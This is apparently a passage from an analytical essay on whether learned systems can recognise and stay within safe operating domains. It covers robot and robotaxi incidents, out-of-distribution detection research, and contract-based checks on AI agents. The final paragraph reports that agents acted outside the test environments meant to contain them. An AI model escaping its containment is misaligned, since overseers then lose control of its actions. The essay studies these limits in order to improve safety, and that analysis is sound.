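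Liu also calculates how little testers can learn about open-ended work from a finite set of tests, on the pessimistic assumption that behaviour in one situation is no guide to behaviour in another. The worst-case error is then half the share of the work that the tests leave out. If testers check the 1,000 most common situations and these make up 90 per cent of the robot's work, their estimate of its behaviour could still be off by 5 percentage points, averaged over all its work. If no situation ever recurs exactly, the worst-case error is the same after a million tests as after none. Real learned models behave alike in similar situations, so testers can do better than this. But they have to know which situations are similar for the robot, which is the same difficulty Poddey and colleagues found in judging whether a sample is representative.

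### Agents doing open-ended research

Research is a good test of framing because researchers have to come up with their own hypotheses and judge for themselves when the problem is solved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model's incoming data has shifted from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and further credit for experiments. It couldn't look up the answers because they were not yet public. The original authors then scored its paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

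The persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented computers. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas.

The agents went wrong in deciding what the results meant and what to do next. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The detector agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining time arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of the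 $3,000 unspent.

The reviews had identified most of the faults that the human experts later found, including hand-picked examples and weak data. But they also listed many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the criticisms about the same weight. The agents seem to have failed to work out what mattered when nobody had decided this beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues describe the problem as poor judgment and a lack of creative problem solving, though they note that some of their co-authors blame faulty logic or say the agents stuck to an early idea.

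Two papers are too few to support a strong conclusion. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were marking, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The human authors spent much longer than six days on their work, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so the agents were held to a far higher standard than acting sensibly in ordinary situations. Most people would also fail to meet it, so it is too strict a test of whether machines are capable of framing.

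The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the result was not peculiar to one model. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. The team has not yet tested Opus 5, and Astra came out after the paper, so these results may already understate what agents can do.

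The delivery robot gets less feedback than a player of ARC-AGI-3, and this difference probably matters. A game shows the result of each move and ends the level when the player wins, whereas research gives no such signal. Crossing a street is somewhere in between, because the robot detects a collision at once but may never detect a near miss.

### Details that do not matter

Simpler tests check whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. In 2024 researchers at Apple took school arithmetic problems and added a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, depending on the model.

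Newer models have replaced all of those, so the figure doesn't show how current ones perform. But the general weakness has not entirely disappeared. Kirgis and colleagues point out that language models still haven't reached top scores on SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, even though they do on far more technical tests. They link this to the behaviour of their own agents, because both involve failing to question the premise of a request.

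These problems are small worlds too, since each has one right answer and supplies everything needed to find it. They are also slightly unfair, because a listener normally assumes that whatever a speaker mentions is worth attention, which is the starting point of Sperber and Wilson's theory. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned a habit that works in nearly all conversation. McCarthy made a matching point about puzzles, where we assume that anything unmentioned is absent. The delivery robot can't use either convention, because a street contains many things that don't matter and nobody has arranged it to make the relevant ones stand out.

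### Propositions inside a network

Logicists may suspect that a model that acts well has learned the facts they wanted to write down, but stores them differently. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025) explains what it would take to find out. He wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He uses a looser notion of these attitudes to avoid arguing about whether machines have minds. Under this notion, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

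He argues that finding a system's concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we find a whole proposition, we still need to know whether the network treats it as a fact or a goal.

His best example uses the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play it, then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. The probe could tell whether a given square held a black tile. That alone might be a coincidence, so the researchers altered the activity to match a white tile, and the network then chose moves that suited a white tile. The activity therefore carried information about the square, and the network used that information. Philosophers' theories of what gives a mental state its content mostly rely on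 these two features.

If this counts as representing that there is a black tile on a square, then a learned model can hold a proposition without representing it explicitly. Nobody can read the proposition as a sentence in the model's weights, and it may not behave like one either. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A logical database with the same false fact would answer both where the Eiffel Tower is and which tower is in Rome. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without a "language of thought", so logicists can't treat his programme as support for their own architecture.

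An Othello board has only 64 squares, each black, white or empty, so the researchers could list every proposition about the board and check which were true. Chalmers admits that such probes only work if someone already knows the truth, which is much harder in realistic cases. Each probe also tests only for a proposition that somebody chose in advance. Chalmers hopes for a "thought log" that would record all of a system's important attitudes, including ones nobody expected, but thinks it may take decades. Until then, an engineer has to think of fallen cables before testing whether the robot represents one.

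Thalmann (2026) asks about knowledge rather than representation in a Vienna master's thesis, *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*. Thalmann argues that a trained network has a thin sort of know-how within its training domain, but not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's full sense, which requires having a body and meaning what one does. The network's statements can count as knowledge when people check and correct it properly, but Thalmann gives most of the credit to those people. In the delivery robot's case, much of the knowledge of streets would then belong to the company.

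### Sun on models and symbols

Jun Sun, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every model simplifies reality and that explicit reasoning makes up for what the simplification leaves out. On this account, explicit reasoning once seemed so important because early computers could hold only very simple models and so had to reason a lot. A model that captures more of the world needs less explicit reasoning.

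Sun gives the example of a road junction, where a human driver can't track every vehicle, so a traffic light reduces the whole scene to three colours. Self-driving cars that shared detailed predictions could work out whether it was safe to go without the light. But the light would stay, because a pedestrian can't inspect the cars' predictions and a city can't write laws about them. Sun concludes that symbols will matter less inside machines and more between machines and people, who need them to state requirements and check what the machines do.

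The second half of this argument is persuasive. However the delivery robot works internally, the company still has to write down that it must never start a crossing it can't finish, and somebody has to check that it doesn't. Nolte and colleagues similarly found that learned systems still need a careful specification.

The first half is less secure. Sun gives no experiments, and his principle needs some care, because he also says that no reasoning can restore a distinction a model never recorded, such as the glass door. Reasoning can only draw out what follows from the information the model kept. Astra is also an awkward case, because it is a far richer model than anything from the 1980s, yet it wrote more symbols when given unfamiliar games, including its own notation and small programs. Sun accepts that machines will keep using symbols where they help. A rich model may need little explicit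 reasoning in familiar settings and more in new ones, in which case symbols would still be useful in the very settings where framing is hardest.

### Results that would move each side

A telling test of whether explicit statements are necessary would be to give a model like Astra unfamiliar games while preventing it from writing notes or reasoning in words. If it did just as well, the case that they are necessary would be much weaker. If its score collapsed, logicists could say that learning had rediscovered their method. Astra's score of 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none" hints at the first result, but it may still have used something like explicit notes at that setting.

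Critics in Dreyfus's tradition should change their minds if somebody extracted a readable set of rules from a trained network and a system using only those rules crossed new streets as well as the network did. That would show that rules can determine what is relevant and that people had just been bad at writing them. The critics could not dismiss the result because the network had learned the rules from examples, since the regress argument is about using rules, wherever they came from.

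It is harder to say what would persuade Jaeger and colleagues, who don't count surprising behaviour as evidence. They could make this clearer by naming a test task in advance. Their coconut example would work if a robot that had not been programmed to open coconuts had to open one in an unfamiliar garage, using whatever it found there. If the robot repeatedly succeeded in new places, with tools its makers had not foreseen, any difference they still defended would have no effect on what the robot can do.

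If stronger models still fail in the ways Kirgis and colleagues found, people who expect training to solve the problem have reason to worry. The team plans to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5. If those agents write better code but still abandon good ideas after a few hours, then whatever improved their engineering did not improve their judgment. The equivalent for robots would be a success rate that rises as more homes are added to the training data, but stays flat on unexpected hazards.

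A company deciding where to send its robot could run a cheaper test. It could ask people who have never seen the training data to leave strange objects along a closed street, including some that matter to the robot, such as a cable, a mannequin in a police uniform or a pane of glass, and some that don't. Then it could count how often the robot stops for objects that don't matter.

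## Whether the boundary of a safe domain can be stated, recognised and kept

A good result on a closed street is evidence about similar streets, so the company has to decide which streets are similar enough. It then needs to write down that boundary, give the robot a way to detect when it has crossed the boundary, and keep the description accurate as the city changes.

### The regress at the boundary

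The company could confine the robot to quiet residential pavements, in dry weather and daylight. These limits are a short list of statements about attributes that somebody chose, the kind of description Dreyfus thought could never settle what matters. On the afternoon of a street party, the weather is dry, the sun is up, and the road has less traffic than usual because the council has closed it. Every condition holds, but forty children are chasing each other round the tables. The designers can add a limit on the number of people, then an exception for a bus queue that is standing still, but they soon face the same problem they had when they tried to define a clear crossing. A critic can fairly say that the company has only moved the relevance problem to the edge of the permitted area.

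Published domains have the same problem. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a system that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. Its domain has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the weather is clear in daylight. The approach cone is a set of ranges for six numbers, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. When they checked a training set for this task, only 7,868 of its 12,212 images, or 64 per cent, lay inside the cone. They could not check the weather or the lighting, because the data did not record them. They also point out that engineers often use learned models because they cannot fully specify the task, so it is awkward to ask them to fully specify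 where the model works.

Data can help draw the boundary, but somebody still has to judge the result. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance give a parking example in which a program learns the limits from simulated runs. Under the printed rules for one combination of light, fog and sun, the car is inside its domain up to about 44 km/h and outside it just above that. Over about 57 km/h, it is inside again if the rain is not too heavy. No engineer would choose that boundary for a car that is parking itself. The rules probably reflect quirks of the simulation, and a person needs knowledge of cars that is not in the rules to see this.

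### Sufficient conditions for staying inside

People who favour confinement can reasonably reply that the company needs only some conditions that are enough for safety and that the robot can check. The robot can treat any situation that doesn't meet them as outside the domain, so the company does not have to describe everything outside it, or even the whole safe region. The robot will also exclude many situations that are safe.

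Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a mathematical version. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate domains, each specifying which inputs can occur inside and which can occur outside. It keeps the candidates that fit the examples seen so far, and accepts a new input only if none of them classifies it as outside. This procedure never accepts an outside input, although it may reject many inside ones until it has seen more examples. The guarantee depends on the true domain being among the candidates, so the initial set has to be broad enough to include it.

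The reply works well for the delivery robot in a hospital corridor. If the robot weighs 40 kilograms and a mechanical governor limits it to half a metre a second, it carries 5 joules of energy, about as much as a bag of sugar dropped from knee height. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second it would carry nine times as much. The low speed limits the force of a collision with a nurse, a glass door or something nobody has thought of. This physical limit ends the regress, because the designers need neither a list of what the robot might hit nor another rule about relevance.

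The condition rules out only one kind of harm. A slow robot can still block a fire exit, roll over an oxygen tube or carry an infection from one ward to another. The designers have to think of each kind of harm before they can find a condition that rules it out. This is easier than listing everything the robot might meet, because there are far fewer kinds of harm than things in the world. But McCarthy's critic, who suggested the sea monster, could probably still name a harm the designers had missed.

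On the street, most of the energy in a collision would come from other people's vehicles. The robot takes 5.3 seconds to cross an 8-metre road at 1.5 metres a second, and a car at 50 km/h covers 74 metres in that time. A sufficient condition for crossing would therefore be that the robot can see at least 74 metres of empty road in both directions. This assumes that no one drives faster than 50 km/h, and a car at 80 km/h would cover 118 metres. If the designers require the longer distance, one parked van can block the robot's view and keep it from crossing for hours. Sufficient conditions for crossing exist, but on many streets they would hold so rarely that the company would use a delivery van instead of the robot.

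### What no monitor can tell apart

The robot also has to find out whether its conditions hold. Liu's theorem about situations that give the same input applies to monitors too. If some closed glass doors give the scanner the same input as open doorways, a monitor that stops the robot at 99 of every 100 of those doors will also stop it at 99 of every 100 open doorways.

Usually the readings overlap without being identical. Statisticians have a simple limit for this case:

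miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − d

Here d is the largest difference, over all sets of readings, between the probability that a reading falls in the set when the situation is safe and the probability when it is unsafe. It is 0 if every reading is equally likely in both kinds of situation and 1 if the two never produce the same reading. If d is 0.9, a monitor that misses only 1 per cent of unsafe situations must raise the alarm in at least 9 per cent of safe ones. A better algorithm can only approach this limit, but a new sensor can lower it by increasing d.

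Dario and colleagues give a practical example. They took 2,212 test images of runways and added fog, blur, noise or too much light, without changing the recorded position and angles of the aircraft. A monitor that reads only the position and angles cannot detect any of this, since the numbers it uses are the same as before. Dario and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of monitor that engineers often run together:

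| Monitor | What it checks | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | whether the stated operating conditions hold | the aircraft's position and angles |
| Distribution | whether the input resembles the training data | the image's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges |
| Model scope | whether the model seems to be making a mistake | the network's internal activity, compared with its activity when it was right |

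*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain the differences. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few examples. The car may also fail to recognise a sign that was in its training data because the model never learned it properly. A check on the country would catch only the Chinese sign.

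Dario and colleagues score each monitor on the share of dangerous images it rejects, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it rejects by mistake, which they call the "availability cost". Mistaken rejections also affect safety, because people start to ignore or switch off an alarm that keeps going off when nothing is wrong.

### When a system can learn to detect the unfamiliar

Engineers building the monitors that compare inputs with training data can collect as many familiar examples as they like, but not examples of what they have not thought of. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector can learn from familiar examples alone (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*).

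They call a pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, mixed in some proportion, a domain. This is a statistical object and should not be confused with a list of operating conditions. Detection is learnable for a set of such domains if a single training method gets steadily closer to the best available detector as the familiar examples increase, whichever domain in the set it faces. For a set that includes every mixing proportion, this requires

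inf R(α) = (1 − α) × inf R(in) + α × inf R(out)

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, R(in) and R(out) are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, R(α) is the overall error rate, and "inf" means the lowest value that any available detector can reach. In words, one detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as two specialists would, each handling one kind.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs breaks this condition. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. If some inputs could be of either kind, any single detector makes some mistakes, so the left-hand side is more than zero. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data does not show, so no method works for all possible domains.

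Keeping the two kinds of input separate is not enough to make detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable across all separate domains if the detectors have limited complexity and there are infinitely many possible inputs. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, it is learnable across these domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital camera technically meets that condition, but the result concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, and a camera with a million pixels can produce more images than any fleet could record.

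Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in some narrower sets of domains, such as images where the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They warn engineers not to expect one algorithm that works everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their paper, reaches similar conclusions for detectors that only have to rank inputs by familiarity.

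Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen one of the negative results by showing that separation alone is not always enough, even when any detector is allowed. They also prove that their cautious procedure succeeds if a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In general, nobody can say in advance how many examples the procedure will need, but a fixed number is enough if the familiar inputs are also confined to a region of known size. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and standard tests have properties like these.

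The robot's safety then depends on whether dangerous things look different from its training data. A horse on the pavement looks nothing like that data, but a police officer directing traffic looks very much like a pedestrian waving to a friend, and a black cable looks like a crack in the road. The most encouraging theorems no longer apply to the officer and the cable, although the theorems do not imply that a detector must fail on them.

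### What detectors achieve in tests

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested the most common way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is to take a network trained to classify familiar things and look for signs that a new input is odd. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features for a new picture were from those for familiar ones scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

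In their next experiment, they used four networks trained on a much larger collection of photographs and kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. This raised the average score by more than ten percentage points. But they could choose those features only because they had examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. The choice also did not carry over to other collections. With one network, the features that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse at spotting pictures of textures or wildlife. This is a clear case of the critics' relevance problem returning at the boundary, here in a learned model rather than a set of rules.

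Li and colleagues go further and call the whole approach misconceived, because being unsure which category an input belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any. They argue that larger networks and extra training on odd examples do not remove the mismatch. That seems right about networks trained only to classify inputs, but it does not settle whether a robot needs to detect unfamiliar ones. A robot that brakes for any solid object can be safe around dogs without recognising that they are new to it.

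Results are better in other recent tests, but they cover only part of what the robot needs to know. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper, reports that several detectors trained on a standard set of small photographs still score highly at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but do much worse at identifying which kind of unfamiliar image they have been given. The robot needs to know the kind because it should slow down in fog but stop if its camera is broken.

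*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best detector changes with the collection of familiar images, so an engineer should not choose a detector for hospital corridors from rankings based on holiday photographs. The paper also identifies a picture that appears in both the "familiar" and the "unfamiliar" half of a traditional test, which means even a perfect detector could not have scored full marks. One duplicate does not show how common the problem is.

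Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms. The distribution monitor in the runway study flags an image if any of four properties is extreme. If each check rejects 1 per cent of familiar images and the four checks are independent, the monitor rejects about 4 per cent. At ten images a second, that averages one false alarm every two or three seconds. The alarms would come in bursts because successive images are much alike, but the robot still could not stop for each one.

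The usual remedy is to wait for evidence to build up. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the task as detecting when a car's prediction errors start to follow a different pattern. It measures the average delay before detection in the worst case and the average time between false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting longer, but the vehicle keeps moving. In two seconds, the delivery robot travels 3 metres at walking pace, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres.

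### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

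The place and the weather were within the car's operating conditions. The designers had permitted dark, dry city roads but left out something that people do on them every day. This supports the critics' point that a car can meet every condition on its list and still lack what it needs to act safely.

Even with the omission, a rule to slow down for any object of uncertain path, whatever its category, might well have saved Herzberg's life. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it could have stopped in less than 30 metres. After the software recognised that a collision was imminent, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

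This was also not a test of confinement without supervision, because a safety operator was supposed to take over. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. People are bad at monitoring machines that almost always work, so a company that relies on a human monitor needs evidence about the person as well as the software.

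### Cruise in San Francisco

The fallback can go wrong too. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not detected her underneath.

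Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another one. The designers made this a general rule, with the unstated condition that nobody is under the car. The car had already stopped when it broke that condition by pulling over. The case shows that a safe response needs its own domain, with its own assumptions and sensors to check them. It is not evidence that stopping is unsafe, or that this accident was common: Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

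Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. By then California had suspended its permits for driverless operation. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over those reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Although a software update could correct the technical fault, the omission raised the question of whether anyone could rely on the company to report the next one. The case for learning after release depends on reliable reporting as much as on good sensors.

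### Waymo and the power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and added to traffic jams. The company suspended its service until the next day.

The cars had recognised the situation. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what it had detected. With so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road.

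Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and 10 a minute arrive on a normal day. If a power cut raises arrivals to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes for an answer.

The power cut therefore counts against an assumption in many safety arguments, that vehicles leave their normal conditions one at a time. A fallback tested on a single car may fail when the whole fleet needs it. The delivery robots would have the same trouble if a sudden storm made them all call the operator. But the incident is weak evidence that machines cannot work out what is relevant, since the cars mostly interpreted dark traffic lights correctly. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they would hesitate less, and by improving its emergency plans. These changes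 are a plausible remedy for power cuts but do less to prevent a flood of requests from another cause.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the federal road safety agency began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had started counting similar cases there.

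Waymo installed the corrected software by mid-November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The Austin district kept reporting violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. In one case that month, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

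School buses are a predictable part of traffic. They are bright yellow, they run at the same times every weekday, and the law about them is written down. The boundary was easy to state, but the cars still crossed it. If anything, the case shows that a learned system can fail to follow an explicit rule even when the rule is very clear.

It also shows why a recall does not prove that a fault has been fixed. The company corrects what it believes to be the cause, and only later observation can show whether it was right. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, but the children's safety depended partly on luck. Waymo's good crash record does not show whether the fault was fixed, because passing a bus counts as a crash only if the car hits someone.

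### Domains that change

As Poddey and colleagues warned, a correctly stated domain can go out of date when something new arrives, such as the rental scooter. Rules also change. Since January 2023, California law has let police stop people for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision, so designers now have even less reason to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as rare misbehaviour. The machines themselves may also change habits, since pedestrians who learn that a robot always gives way have less reason to wait for it.

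A safety figure can become wrong even when nothing new appears in the world, as the robot's trouble with wet leaves showed. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier that is better with cats than with dogs is right 94 per cent of the time on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. If a neighbourhood slowly fills up with dogs, a monitor that examines each picture separately will miss the change because each picture is ordinary. The company has to count the dogs over weeks to notice it.

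Detecting a change by counting near misses takes time. Suppose the robots make 2,000 deliveries a week and have two near misses in an average week. Then the true rate doubles. A week with four near misses would be weak evidence of the change, since chance alone produces four or more about one week in seven at the old rate. After ten weeks, the company would have about 40 near misses instead of the expected 20, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. By then the robots would have made 20,000 deliveries in a domain that no longer matched its description.

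Hodge and colleagues conclude that a company needs to maintain its safety case for as long as the system operates. Besides monitoring the case's assumptions, the company should decide beforehand who responds to an alert, what happens immediately, and how to fix the cause. A worn sensor mounting can shift the data as much as a change in the weather can, so the company has to account for changes in the machine as well as in its surroundings.

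A recall can correct a whole fleet quickly, but it usually starts with an accident. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software mispredicted where the pickup would go. The two cars were identical and made the same mistake, as Poddey and colleagues would expect of a false assumption in the design. Waymo could also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers, and it had updated the fleet before it filed the recall in February 2024.

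A more cautious company could give each condition in its domain an expiry date, so that "few cyclists before 8 a.m." would lapse unless someone had counted the cyclists in the past year. This would be tedious and would sometimes take robots out of service needlessly, but it would also catch slow changes that never trigger an alarm, if the company was counting the right things.

### Agents without a natural domain

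A general-purpose agent is a language model that plans and carries out tasks with software tools or a body. Unlike a street robot, it has no map of where it will operate, because it takes on whatever its user asks. Booking a flight, repairing a program and answering a complaint have no common set of conditions, like weather and road type for a vehicle, that could define a domain. The agent may also change its surroundings as it works, by installing a program or writing to a stranger, so nobody can specify in advance the conditions it will work in.

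In the May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a way to give such agents a boundary. They build on assume-guarantee contracts, in which each part of a system guarantees something provided that its surroundings meet a stated assumption, and that guarantee becomes the next part's assumption.

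Their example is a robot in a care home. A carer asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if anyone needs it, and not disturb people who are resting. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers:

1. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot has looked at the building. It rejects a plan that forgets the water or takes a camera through a bathroom.
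2. The operational layer checks the state of the building against the domain, which is a certified set of world states. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. It can also limit which tools the robot uses and how long it may go on before a check.
3. The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass.

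Bensalem and colleagues argue that one filter could not do all this because the information arrives at different times. For example, nobody can check a corridor before looking at it. This is a persuasive argument for checking at three stages, but a plan that passes all three may still be unsafe, because each layer checks only what somebody put in its contract.

If the three layers keep their guarantees in 99, 98 and 99 per cent of tasks, all three hold in at least 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.99 − 2 = 96 per cent of tasks, however their failures are related. Four unsafe tasks in a hundred would be far too many in a care home. This calculation could guarantee no more than one in a million only if each layer failed about once in 3 million tasks or less. Showing that for a single layer would take roughly 9 million trials without a failure.

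A second formula in the paper is meant to improve on this by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it is wrong if all three can fail at once. Suppose one fault makes all three fail together in 10 per cent of tasks, and they never fail otherwise, so the agent is safe 90 per cent of the time. The first formula gives 70 per cent, which is pessimistic but correct as a minimum. The second gives 100 per cent. The error matters because Bensalem and colleagues warn that the layers may share a language model, and a shared model could make them fail together.

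They acknowledge other gaps. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so its runs are not the independent trials that standard statistical methods require. Replacing the language model means estimating every probability again. The guarantees also hold only while conditions resemble those at certification, so they no longer apply if the care home changes its routines or the model starts producing new kinds of plan.

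For this last problem, Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from the assumptions reduces safety only slightly. This requires a measure of how far one behaviour is from another. Engineers have such measures for time and speed, but Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet has one for the meanings a language model handles, where two plans can differ by one word and have very different results. The request "Bring water to Room 12" is harmless unless the resident must not drink before an operation. A measure that put those two cases far apart would have to include much of what Dreyfus said could not be written down.

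Until someone has such a measure, a company can rely on sufficient conditions. It can give a software agent copies of files instead of the originals, a short list of permitted websites, a spending limit and no way to send email. Much like the robot's speed governor, these restrictions limit some kinds of harm without anyone having to predict the agent's plans. But they also rule out much of the work people want agents to do, and they offer no protection if the agent finds a way round them. Several developers reported in 2026 that their agents had acted outside the test environments meant to contain them.
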